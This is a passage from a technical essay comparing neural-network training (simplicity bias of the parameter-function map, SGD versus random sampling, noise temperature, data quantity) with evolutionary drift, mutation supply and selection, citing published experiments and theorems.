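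Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured P(f) in a very small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, and a function assigns an output to each, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions. The network can express almost all of them. If all were equally frequent, ten billion random draws would practically never produce the same function twice.

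The actual frequencies were extremely uneven and closely followed Zipf's law, in which the tenth most frequent item is a tenth as common as the first and the hundredth is a hundredth as common. For this network, the function of rank r has a probability of about 1/(89r), where 89 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. The most frequent function therefore turns up about once in 89 draws. The formula implies that the probabilities of all the functions span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can cover only about the top eight of those orders. The rest of the range is extrapolated, as it is for the rarest RNA structures.

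The formula also implies that about half of all random draws produce a rare function, one that is not among the 10¹⁹ most frequent. A random network therefore does not reliably compute a simple function, and excluding most of the complicated ones takes training data.

All the high-probability functions were simple, in the sense that a compression algorithm could describe their outputs briefly. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with an upper limit from information theory,

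P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b),

where K is the estimated number of bits needed to describe f, and a and b are constants for the map. The limit resembles the one on phenotype transitions described earlier. It does not prove that a map is biased, only that any bias must favour simple outputs. If the function that a network is supposed to learn is simple too, this bias helps the network generalise, or give correct outputs for examples outside the training set. When they trained the small network on more complex target functions, it generalised worse.

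### From random draws to trained networks

Now suppose that researchers discard every random draw that fails to fit a training set S. The share of function f among the remaining draws is P(f|S), which statisticians call the Bayesian posterior probability. For a function that fits the data,

P(f|S) = P(f)/P(S),

where P(S) is the chance that a random draw fits the training set. For all other functions, P(f|S) is zero. The data thus remove functions but do not change the relative frequencies of those that fit. If only two functions fit, with probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, their shares are 99.9% and 0.1%.

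The corresponding quantity for training is the chance that SGD ends at f, which researchers estimate by training the network many times from new random starting points. The 2018 paper simply assumed that this chance is close to P(f|S). In its words, SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". The assumption is valuable because learning theory provides a guarantee for networks drawn at random from those that fit. If there are m training examples, their expected error rate ε on new examples satisfies

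−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1),

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Take 10,000 examples with two possible labels and let δ be 0.05. If random networks fitted the labels only as often as coin flips would, P(S) would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the guaranteed error rate would be 50%, which is useless. If P(S) is 10⁻⁴³⁴, the guarantee improves to just under 10%. Nobody could ever find a fitting network by random draws at such odds, but the networks would generalise fairly well. Whether trained networks inherit the guarantee depends on how closely SGD resembles random sampling.

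### A million trained networks

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this directly. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits in the standard MNIST image collection. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, each time from new random parameters, and stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no errors. They recorded the labels each trained network gave to 100 other images and treated this list of labels as the network's function. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible lists.

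Randomly drawn networks would never fit 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues approximated P(f|S). The outputs of a random network with infinitely wide layers follow a joint normal distribution on any set of inputs, which makes the network a Gaussian process. A formula then gives the distribution of outputs on the test images for networks that fit the training images. They drew a million functions from this distribution and compared them with the million trained networks.

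| | Trained with SGD | Random sampling (approximation) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate on the 100 test images | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Share of results from the 913 functions found by both | 97.70% | 99.96% |

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results in both samples. Each function's probabilities in the two samples typically agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas the average probability across all possible lists is about 10⁻³⁰. Random sampling found accurate functions even though only about one list in 10²⁵ has three errors or fewer.

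The team found similar, though sometimes looser, agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a text network on film reviews, and with several variants of SGD. Changing the architecture could change both probabilities together. For example, when they added max-pooling, a standard component, to the clothing network, its most accurate function became more frequent both in training and in the approximation.

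The close match on individual functions is less surprising than it looks. Mingard and colleagues found that networks made errors on different test images almost independently, so the probability of a function is roughly the product of the probabilities of its labels. If each of the 100 images has a similar error rate under SGD and random sampling, the probabilities of hundreds of functions will also be similar. The experiment still shows that the same images are difficult under both methods, but this amounts to about 100 comparisons instead of 913.

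Some differences remained. Batch size, learning rate and the choice of optimizer shifted the probabilities somewhat. The team also tried the neural tangent kernel, an approximation of gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. It missed functions that made up about a third of SGD's results, and the team could not yet explain why.

The agreement between training and random sampling mostly broke down when Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. Trained networks then had an error rate of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for random sampling. Functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the random sample but only 24.3% of the trained networks, so about three quarters of the trained networks computed functions that never appeared in the random sample. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to weaker bias, because noisy labels make P(f|S)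 less uneven and let other influences on training have more effect. This explanation is plausible, and it means that SGD samples functions roughly in proportion to their frequency only when the differences in frequency are large enough.

All the functions in these comparisons fit the training labels perfectly, so in evolutionary terms they are about equally fit, although their losses can still differ. The experiments therefore correspond most closely to neutral evolution, where biologists already agree that frequency matters. The experiments do not show training favoring a frequent function with some errors over a rare function with none, because the team discarded every run that failed to fit the data.

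### Fitting data without gradients

If frequency explains why networks generalise, a method that ignores gradients should also produce networks that generalise. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) with "guess and check". They drew every parameter at random between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network classified every training example correctly.

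Guess and check only works with tiny training sets. Coin flips would match 32 labels about once in four billion attempts, and each further example would double the number of attempts needed. Chiang and colleagues therefore gave LeNet, a small image network, between 2 and 32 examples of two kinds of image. LeNet had over 10,000 parameters, so it could fit the training examples and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet the networks found by guess and check did about as well on the test images as those trained with SGD. They proposed the volume hypothesis, according to which, among the parameter settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that do not.

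This result depends on Chiang and colleagues' decision to group networks by training loss and compare SGD with guess and check only within each group. In slides for a talk on the paper, they acknowledge that SGD would otherwise do much better, because most guess-and-check networks have a high loss. Such networks label every training example correctly, but often by only a small margin.

They also tried larger training sets with two search methods that use no gradients. Pattern Search changes one parameter at a time, and the other method looks at random for improvements near the best setting so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD. According to the slides, this does not directly support the volume hypothesis. Both methods improve a network step by step, so, like SGD, they do not sample at random from the networks that fit the training data.

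Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argue that the starting parameters had put SGD at a disadvantage. They used SGD to produce 2,000 LeNet networks that fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and guess and check to produce another 2,000. With starting parameters between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With Kaiming initialization, the usual method of scaling the starting parameters to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3% while guess and check hardly changed.

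Large starting parameters produce large outputs, so once all the labels are right, the loss and gradients are close to zero and SGD practically stops. Guess and check does not have this problem, because multiplying all the parameters of a layer by the same positive number does not change how this type of network classifies images.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted the training data, and nearly all of them improved. Even when they stopped SGD after a single pass through the data, so that its losses resembled those of guess and check, its networks were more accurate than guess-and-check networks with the same loss. In these experiments, the networks that generalise best occupy only a small part of the parameter volume that fits the training data, but SGD still reaches them.

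To separate the optimizer's bias from the architecture's, they varied the network's depth and width and compared the effects on guess and check and on SGD. Adding layers made guess and check less accurate and either did the same to SGD or failed to improve it, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. Widening the layers helped only SGD, which points to the optimizer. They limit the conclusion about depth to small training sets, since deep networks are known to generalise well with enough data.

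Their results seem hard to reconcile with those of Mingard and colleagues. Guess and check made almost five times as many test errors as well-initialized SGD, whereas random sampling made slightly fewer errors than SGD in the MNIST experiment. The experiments differ in the number of training examples, 16 against 10,000, and in what counts as fitting them. In guess and check, an output only has to be on the right side of zero. The formula in the main MNIST calculation favours outputs close to the target values of 1 and −1, so it largely excludes networks that are only just right. This probably makes random sampling look better than guess and check would. Mingard and colleagues also used a version that only requires correct labels, and its match with training was strong but less exact. They suspect that the additional approximation this version needs is the reason.

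Peleg and Hein object to the approximation because it assumes infinitely wide networks, and real networks are finite. Mingard and colleagues chose wide layers to stay close to that limit, and they cite earlier work in which the approximation predicted P(f) accurately for finite networks. The approximation cannot be checked directly with 10,000 training examples, for the same reason it was needed.

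### Two proofs that point in different directions

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that guess and check can fail where gradient descent succeeds. The task is to reconstruct a matrix (a table of numbers) from a few measurements. The true matrix has low rank, meaning that a few patterns of rows and columns generate all its entries. The network represents its answer as a product of several matrices, one for each layer.

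If the layers are very wide, the entries of a random product become practically independent. Draws that fit the measurements then contain no information about the unmeasured part of the matrix, so guess and check predicts that part no better than a random network that ignores the data. Yet an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent recovers the matrix well with two layers and small starting parameters. Frequency doesn't help in this case, so the success must come from the optimizer.

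Having many layers reverses the result. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, the simplest non-zero kind, so random draws that fit the measurements recover a rank-one matrix almost perfectly. Both theorems apply to simplified networks, and the one on width does not cover ReLU, the type of unit used in most of the experiments above.

A proof for ReLU networks is more favourable to the volume hypothesis. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a large network of width W and depth D whose parameters are drawn uniformly from all the settings within fixed limits that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can already compute the target function, the error rate of the large one is at most about

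wdWD/n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. For a network 1,000 units wide and ten layers deep, and a target that needs only ten units in each of three layers, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has around nine million parameters. The guarantee holds because the larger network can reproduce the smaller one in a vast number of ways, much as an RNA structure with many unconstrained positions has many sequences. A version of it survives even if an adversary corrupts some of the training labels.

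The proofs do not contradict each other, because Madhow and Wang's limit weakens as W grows. Their theorem shows that frequency can be enough for generalisation, but not that SGD generalises for this reason, and they point out that nobody could carry out such random sampling in practice.

### Gradients are not random mutations

Many researchers attribute generalisation mainly to the training method. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, describes a widespread belief that gradient-based training is itself biased towards solutions that generalise well. This view leads to a fundamental objection to the comparison with evolution. A fitter phenotype can lose because mutation has not yet produced it, but SGD does not depend on a chance mutation. The gradient directs every step, so a function may be easy to reach even if it is extremely rare among random parameter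 settings.

Gradient descent could find a rare function more often than a common one. Suppose a network has a single parameter between 0 and 1, function A fits the data when the parameter is between 0.10 and 0.20, and function B fits when it is between 0.60 and 0.61. Random sampling finds A ten times as often as B. But if the loss peaks at 0.30 and slopes down towards A on one side and B on the other, gradient descent with small steps finds A from only 30% of starting points and B from 70%. How often training finds a function depends on the size of its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to it, rather than on the volume in which the function fits.

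Mingard and colleagues reply that basins of attraction should roughly follow volumes if the volumes differ enough. In the example, the slopes only had to overcome a factor of ten. In their MNIST calculations, P(f|S) varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and only a very unusual landscape would cancel such differences. The breakdown with random labels fits this reply, because the agreement weakened when the bias weakened. However, Mingard and colleagues present the argument as a heuristic, and the matrix theorem shows that an optimizer can have a strong bias of its own.

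Volume is related to the basin much as phenotype frequency is related to the mutation probability φ, because φ and the basin both depend on where the search begins and which steps it can take. The experiments on networks show the dependence on the starting point, since SGD's accuracy rose by almost 13 percentage points when only the distribution of starting parameters changed.

Mingard and colleagues consider two explanations for why SGD might find functions in proportion to their frequency. The first is that gradient descent with a little random noise eventually visits parameter settings according to a Boltzmann distribution, as in the equilibrium account of evolution. The second is the arrival of the frequent, which concerns what a search reaches first. They find the second a better analogy because reaching the Boltzmann distribution may take prohibitively long and they stopped training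 as soon as the errors disappeared, but they say that it needs further exploration. One difference is that mutation introduces random variants throughout evolution, whereas much of the randomness in SGD comes from the starting parameters and the rest from the random batches of examples.

Another reply is that random mutation and gradient descent can be almost the same process. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a single network that changes by mutation. Each step adds a small random number with standard deviation σ to every parameter. The network keeps the change if the loss falls. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means stricter selection. For very small mutations, they proved that the parameters follow gradient descent with added random noise and a learning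 rate of

βσ²/2.

If training rejects every mutation that increases the loss, the network follows a version of gradient descent in which step length does not depend on the steepness of the slope. In simulations with a 7,489-parameter network, the average of 100 mutating networks was essentially the same as the network that gradient descent produced.

The correspondence requires each mutation to change the loss only slightly. For example, with β = 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.0001, σ is about 0.00045. As mutations become larger, the process first deviates from gradient descent but still learns. Eventually the mutations are too large for it to learn in any reasonable time.

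This result counters the claim that mutation and gradients differ in principle, but it does not justify the comparison with rare phenotypes. When mutations are tiny, about half of them reduce the loss wherever the loss has a slope, so training does not have to wait for an improvement. In contrast, a mutation that gives an RNA strand a new fold is a jump, and most sequences may have no neighbour with the required fold. The proof does not cover such jumps, on which the arrival of the frequent depends.

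Later methods confirm that gradients are not essential for training, but they do not test the volume hypothesis either. In *RSO*, Tripathi and Singh (2020) trained deep networks by randomly changing one parameter at a time and keeping each change that reduced the loss on a batch of examples. *Iterative RandOpt* adds random noise to a whole seven-billion-parameter language model many times, selects the variants that do best on a task, combines their answers by majority vote, and then trains one model to reproduce the result. After several rounds, the model solved 92.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and outperformed three established training methods that used the same amount of computation. Because the noise is added to a model already trained with gradients, this result shows that useful variants are common near such a model, but it does not measure how common they are among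 random parameters.

### What researchers have measured so far

The measured frequencies come from small networks or narrow definitions of a function:

| Network and task | What identifies a function | Source of the frequencies | Range covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven binary inputs | Outputs on all 128 inputs | Ten billion random draws | About 8 orders of magnitude, extrapolated to 39 |
| Odd and even digits, 10,000 training images | Labels of 100 test images | Gaussian process approximation | Hundreds of orders of magnitude, but at most 6 in the comparison with SGD |
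| Film reviews, 45,000 training examples | Labels of 50 test reviews | Gaussian process approximation | At most 4 in the comparison with training |
| Two kinds of image, up to 32 training examples | Only the test accuracy | Guess and check | Individual functions not measured |

The number of training runs limits the comparisons with SGD. A million runs are too few to measure the probability of a function that training finds once in a billion runs. Mingard and colleagues could therefore only conjecture that training avoids inaccurate functions as strongly as random sampling does. Each "function" in the MNIST experiment is also a large group of functions, because networks that agree on 100 images may disagree on many others. Testing on more images would distinguish more of these functions, but doubling the number of images roughly squares the number of runs required.

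*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) proposes measuring how much parameter settings change a network's output probabilities instead of how well they fit the training data. This measure is closer to a function's frequency, because two settings can have the same training loss but produce different outputs on new inputs.

None of these measurements concerns the goals of trained agents. Two agents with different goals might behave identically in training, just as two functions can fit the same labels. To measure which goal is more common among parameter settings that do equally well in training, researchers would first have to define which behaviour counts as pursuing each goal in situations that did not occur in training. They would then have to estimate how many of those settings lead to each behaviour, and how often training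 finds them.

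## Learning rate, batch size and training time compared with drift and mutation supply

Nearly all the networks in those experiments fitted their training data perfectly, so a frequent function rarely had to compete with one that had a lower error. Whether it could win depends on how strictly training follows the loss. In evolution at equilibrium, population size determines how strictly evolution follows fitness. In SGD, the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples used in each update) have a similar effect, which researchers often describe as a temperature.

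### Where the noise comes from

Exact gradient descent averages the gradient over all training examples, whereas SGD uses a random batch, so the direction of each step depends on the batch. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) measured how much the direction varied in a network with about 10,000 parameters trained to recognise handwritten digits. Steps from different batches of 1,024 images pointed in almost the same direction. With batches of four images, the most common angle between two steps was about 80 degrees.

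The strength of this noise follows from a short calculation. Let η be the learning rate, b the batch size, and c the variance of the gradient between single examples, measured along one direction in parameter space. An average over b examples has a variance of c/b. Each step multiplies the gradient by η, so it adds a random displacement with a variance of η²c/b. Smaller steps add less noise, but training then needs more of them, about 1/η to cover a given distance. The variances of independent displacements add up, so the total over that distance is

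(1/η) × η²c/b = ηc/b.

Doubling the batch size therefore reduces the noise as much as halving the learning rate.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, used this approach to work out where SGD ends up if the learning rate stays constant. They assumed that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong throughout the region, that steps are small, and that the loss is bowl-shaped around its minimum. Under these assumptions, the network keeps moving around the minimum indefinitely, and the variance of its position is proportional to η/b.

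In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) tested the ratio of learning rate to batch size. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 800 units on 1,000 images of digits, using batches of 1 to 1,000 images. Accuracy on new images was highest at an intermediate batch size, which rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, as expected if a certain amount of noise works best. Above a learning rate of about 3, accuracy fell even at the best batch size, so the ratio no longer described training adequately. Smith and Le also showed that momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, increases the noise tenfold at its usual setting of 0.9.

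Mingard and colleagues trained networks repeatedly and identified which function each run learned, which accuracy alone does not show. Batch size had a modest effect on how often training found each function, and changing the learning rate could compensate for it. This supports the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/b, as the relevant quantity.

### Temperature and population size

If the noise is equally strong everywhere and in every direction, SGD with small steps eventually visits each parameter setting with a probability proportional to

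exp(−loss/T), where T = ηc/(2b).

This is the Boltzmann distribution again, with T as the temperature. Now consider a basin, a region of parameter settings around a minimum, with volume V and roughly constant loss. Its long-run share is proportional to V × exp(−loss/T). The corresponding expression for a phenotype was G × w^(2(N−1)), where G is the number of genotypes and w the fitness. The two have the same form if volume takes the place of G, negative loss takes the place of log fitness, and

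T = 1/(2(N − 1)), or about 1/(2N).

SGD then behaves like a population of about b/(ηc) individuals. This equivalent population size increases with batch size and decreases with learning rate. Both equilibrium formulas are published, but b/(ηc) is an inference from combining them.

Suppose that one basin is a million times larger than another but has a loss that is higher by 0.01. The larger basin has the greater long-run share if T × ln(1,000,000) exceeds 0.01, which means a T above 0.00072. The table shows the odds for a learning rate of 0.1 and c = 1:

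| Batch size | T | Equivalent population | Long-run odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.002 | 250 | 6,700 to 1 for the larger basin |
| 50 | 0.001 | 500 | 45 to 1 for the larger basin |
| 69 | 0.00072 | 690 | About even |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 485 to 1 for the basin with lower loss |

Doubling the batch size from 50 to 100 reverses the preference. A millionfold difference in volume can come from a small difference in width, because volume is a product over all directions. In a network with 1,000 parameters, a basin that is 1.4% wider in every direction has a million times the volume.

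Kucharavy and colleagues linked population genetics to SGD more directly. They turned a model with rare mutants and strong selection into a training method that tries N random changes to the parameters at each step and keeps the best. They proved that, as N grows and the changes become smaller, the average step approaches the SGD step. When N is small, the step is noisy, and they compare this noise to drift. However, N is the number of changes tried at each step, which is closer to mutation supply, and drift occurs no matter how many mutants there are.

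*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) rejects thermal noise as a model of genetic drift and derives SGD from equations for a large asexual population divided into groups. In this derivation, the learning rate corresponds to the genetic variance within a group, because selection shifts the average faster when individuals differ more. The strength of drift depends on the mutation rate and on changes in this variance, so batch size does not affect it. Whitelam and colleagues instead related the learning rate to the size of mutations and the strictness of selection.

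These readings are compatible to some extent, because the learning rate sets both the speed of training and its noise. Batch size changes only the noise, which makes it the cleaner counterpart of population size. The match is only partial, because a larger population both reduces drift and produces more mutants, whereas a larger batch only makes the direction of each step more accurate.

### Noise that changes from place to place

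Huang and Deng (2026) report in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that researchers still use η/b to measure effective temperature, but generally no longer expect real training to follow the Boltzmann distribution. This is because the noise depends on the network's parameters and is usually strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply.

This can change which basin SGD occupies most often. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, proved that each basin's long-run share is roughly proportional to exp(−E/η), where the energy E depends on both the loss and the noise. With uniform noise, this gives the same bias toward low loss as before. With non-uniform noise, the basin with the lowest energy may not have the lowest loss.

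For example, suppose two basins of equal size lie on either side of a ridge. The ridge is 0.010 above the floor of the first basin and 0.015 above the floor of the second, so the second has the lower loss. If T is 0.001 on both sides, SGD is about 150 times as likely to be in the second basin as in the first. But if T is 0.002 on the second basin's side, SGD escapes from that basin so easily that it is about 12 times as likely to be in the first. The evolutionary equivalent would be a population that shrank by half whenever it evolved the fitter phenotype.

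The theorem describes the limit of small learning rates, in which differences in energy outweigh any fixed difference in volume, so it does not establish when a large volume outweighs a lower loss.

Uneven noise also undermines the derivation of the evolutionary formula, which relied on detailed balance, meaning that moves from one genotype to another are as common as moves back. Huang and Deng explain that SGD can violate this condition and keep circulating through parameter space even after the loss has stabilised. According to *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025), Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto found that SGD's long-run distribution follows the training loss only if the noise is the same in every direction.

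Noise can also disappear when a network fits every training example perfectly, because each example's gradient is then zero and no batch changes the parameters. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, studied this with two versions of an image network, a narrow one that could not fit all its training images and a wide one that could. They trained both for 1.6 million steps with batches of 128 images and a range of constant learning rates. In each run they measured the loss and estimated the entropy of the parameters, which reflects how widely they kept moving. They defined temperature as the change in loss divided by the change in entropy.

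In the narrow network, the temperature rose steadily with the learning rate. The wide network behaved similarly at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01, but at lower rates its temperature fell towards zero during training and the network approached a minimum. The noise did not fade quite as fast as the theory of a perfect fit requires, though it came closer with fewer training images.

These results support a weaker claim than the two-basin calculation needs. Sadrtdinov and colleagues inferred the temperature from the same measurements they used to test the theory, and they did not vary the batch size. They also estimated the spread from 1,000 successive points of a single run, which shows how far a network moves around where it settled, but not whether separate runs end up in basins according to their volume.

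A population whose members all have the same phenotype still drifts through its neutral set, whereas a network trained with plain SGD loses its noise and stops moving once it fits its data perfectly, even if a vast connected region of equally good settings surrounds it. Changing some labels at random at every step can restore the movement. Huang and Deng describe how the network then drifts slowly along the region of perfect fit, in some models towards flatter or simpler solutions.

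### Why training rarely reaches equilibrium

Even with ideal noise, SGD might take far too long to reach its long-run distribution. The time to cross a ridge of height h grows roughly as exp(h/T). For a ridge of 0.02, this factor is about 22,000 with the batch size of 25 in the table, 490 million with 50, and 2 × 10¹⁷ with 100. Doubling the batch size from 50 to 100 makes the lower-loss basin the more probable one in the long run, but also makes it practically unreachable from the other side of the ridge.

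The noise in actual training can make it easier to cross a ridge out of a basin. If the noise grows with the loss, the crossing time depends on the ratio of the loss on the ridge to the loss in the basin, and it rises much less steeply as the learning rate falls. Mori and colleagues derived this result, which Huang and Deng consider a good explanation for SGD's preference for flat minima. Even so, the hardest set of obstacles on the way largely determines how long SGD takes to reach the lowest loss, as Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues proved in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025). *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) questions whether modern training ever settles into a stable distribution.

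Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training. Huang and Deng compare the result to the freezing of a glass, in which particles get stuck before they reach their lowest-energy arrangement. A falling learning rate is analogous to a population that starts small and then grows. Drift can carry the population across fitness valleys while it is small, but selection keeps it on whichever peak it has reached once it is large. Its final size is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome.

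To test the two-basin prediction, researchers would need a network small enough to measure how often random parameters produce each function, and a task on which a frequent function has a slightly higher loss than a rare one. They could add artificial noise of equal strength in every direction, start many runs in each basin, and vary T. If the temperature account is right, the more common outcome should switch from the rare function to the frequent one when T reaches the difference in loss divided by the logarithm of the volume ratio.

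### Large steps without noise

A high learning rate also has effects that don't depend on chance. Suppose the loss is a bowl with curvature a in one direction. Each step of exact gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηa. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so the network overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step takes the network further away. A minimum is stable only if its curvature is below 2/η, which is 20 here.

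Large networks often train at this limit. Under full-batch gradient descent, the largest curvature tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then stay near that value, a state called the edge of stability. A higher learning rate therefore rules out narrow minima that a lower one would allow, even without sampling noise. SGD typically stays at lower curvatures.

Drift has no such effect, so the equivalent population size cannot explain it. Survival of the flattest is a closer match, though this comparison is also an inference. In both cases, a narrow solution is lost because the changes made at each step disrupt it. But enough extra fitness can make up for a phenotype's low robustness, whereas a minimum whose curvature exceeds the limit is unstable however low its loss.

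Near the maximum curvature, noise and step size interact. In a one-parameter bowl, noise keeps the average loss above the minimum by T/(2 − ηa). For gentle curvatures this is about T/2, whatever the width of the bowl, as *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) also derives. At 95% of the maximum curvature it is 10T, so the temperature formula underestimates the disadvantage of narrow minima at high learning rates. According to *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025), the formula's continuous-time limit also requires the learning rate and batch size to shrink towards zero together at a fixed ratio, which is impossible in practice because a batch must contain at least one example.

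### Training time as time for discovery

A rare phenotype may fail to evolve in a population because the environment changes before mutation produces it. Training time is also limited, and engineers sometimes stop training early, before the network fits every detail of its training data. The amount of training is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so when Smith and Le compared networks with different learning rates, they gave those with lower rates proportionally more steps.

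Early stopping favours functions that training reaches quickly, which are not necessarily the frequent ones. In the bowl example, gradient descent halves the distance to the minimum in about ln 2/(ηa) steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, this takes about seven steps in a direction with a curvature of 1 and 6,900 steps in a direction with a curvature of 0.001. After 100 steps, the network has practically reached the minimum in the first direction but covered only 1% of the distance in the second. The order in which training fits the directions depends on how steeply the loss changes along each, which is closer to selection than to mutation.

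Rarity itself causes much less delay in training than in a population. Training curves often have long plateaus followed by sudden drops, which look like the wait for a rare mutant. One cause of a plateau is a saddle point, where the loss is level but falls away in some direction. Suppose the network starts slightly displaced in that direction and gradient descent enlarges the displacement by 10% per step. A displacement of 0.001 grows to 1 in about 72 steps, and one of 0.000001 takes about 145, so a displacement a thousand times smaller only doubles the wait. In a population, a phenotype that mutation produces a thousand times less often takes a thousand times longer to appear.

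### Where variation is scarce

The gradient directs each step of ordinary training, and *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* acknowledges this as an objection to classing SGD as cumulative selection. The closest evolutionary counterpart is a population with abundant variation. Grimmer points out that a standard equation for such populations, which Russell Lande developed in the 1970s, is gradient ascent. In it, the average traits change by the gradient of log fitness multiplied by the genetic variances and covariances. Gradient training therefore resembles the case in which Svensson's side has its strongest argument, because improvements do not depend on new mutations.

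Training methods that rely on random changes can test only a limited number of them, but beneficial changes are not always scarce. Kucharavy and colleagues trained a network of 9,854 parameters with only 20 random changes per step, and it exceeded 60% accuracy on handwritten digits after 800 steps. Almost none of these changes would have pointed near the gradient. Even in 100 dimensions, the chance that a random direction lies within 30 degrees of the gradient is around one in 10³¹. The method worked because many other directions also reduced the loss. About half the random changes helped an untrained network, but all of those tested harmed a fully trained one. Beneficial changes become scarce as a network approaches an optimum, as they do in a well-adapted population.

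Random restarts are a second source of variation. Suppose gradient descent reaches a certain solution from a share q of starting points. This share is the size of the solution's basin of attraction, and it is the relevant frequency here. The chance that k independent runs all miss the solution is (1 − q)^k. If q is 0.0001, 100 runs have only a 1% chance of finding the solution, while 10,000 runs have a 63% chance. An engineer who trains only one large network has a supply of one starting point, and even an engineer who trains many networks and keeps the best may miss a better solution because no run started in its basin.

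Reinforcement learning is the closest match to a shortage of mutations. The network tries out behaviours and receives rewards, and training makes the behaviours with above-average rewards more likely. Unlike a labelled example, a reward doesn't show what the network should have done instead. A network cannot receive a reward for a behaviour it never tries.

If a network shows a particular behaviour with probability p in each attempt, the chance that it never does so in n attempts is about e^(−np). The chance that a population produces no mutant of a given phenotype has the same form. Suppose that behaviour A has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1, behaviour B has a probability of 0.00001 and a reward of 10, and all other behaviours have a reward of 0. These probabilities and the tenfold difference in benefit match those of phenotypes A and B in the opening example. If the network makes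 1,000 attempts before each update, A appears about ten times per update and B appears once in 100 updates on average.

In the simplest version of this training, the average push towards a behaviour is its probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward. The push towards A is therefore about 100 times as strong as the push towards B at first. The population-genetic odds B/K are also 100 in this example, because they too multiply a rate of appearance by an advantage. This correspondence is inferred from the two formulas, not taken from a published derivation.

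Reinforcing A also makes B rarer. If training raises the probability of A to 99% before B has earned any reward, the probabilities of all other behaviours shrink together, and B's falls to about one in ten million, so that it appears only once in 10,000 updates. In the two-variant model, by contrast, fixation of the common variant need not make the fitter one rarer.

The shortage is less severe if behaviours share parameters, because a reward for a similar behaviour can make B more likely before the network has tried it. Engineers can also reward novelty or show the network examples of B. These examples are like migrants that bring a new variant into a population.

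## Data quantity and overparameterization compared with selection strength and redundancy

Noise limits how closely SGD follows the loss, much as drift limits how closely evolution follows fitness. The amount of training data also matters, because small differences in loss add up over many examples. The simplest account of this is Bayesian learning, which starts from random parameter settings and weights each by the probability it gives to the data, so the outcome depends on both a solution's volume and its loss.

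### How much data outweighs a larger volume

Suppose that solution A takes up a volume V_A of parameter space and solution B a smaller volume V_B, but B predicts the data better. The loss on an example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, measured in nats. Each example therefore multiplies the weight of a setting by e^(−loss). If the average losses are L_A and L_B, the log-odds in favour of A after n examples are

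ln(V_A/V_B) − n(L_A − L_B).

The volume term stays the same as examples accumulate, while the loss term grows in proportion to n. They cancel at

n* = ln(V_A/V_B) / (L_A − L_B).

If A has a million times the volume and B's loss is lower by 0.01 nats per example, n* is 13.8/0.01, or about 1,400 examples. The table gives n* for other values:

| Volume ratio | Loss gap 0.1 | Loss gap 0.01 | Loss gap 0.001 |
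|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69 | 690 | 6,900 |
| 1 million | 140 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| 10⁵⁰ | 1,200 | 12,000 | 120,000 |

The equilibrium condition for phenotypes has the same form. The product of n and the loss gap corresponds to 2Ns, so learning from n examples is about as strict as selection in a population of n/2. Again, only the logarithm of the ratio matters, so a modest amount of data is enough to overcome even a ratio of 10⁵⁰.

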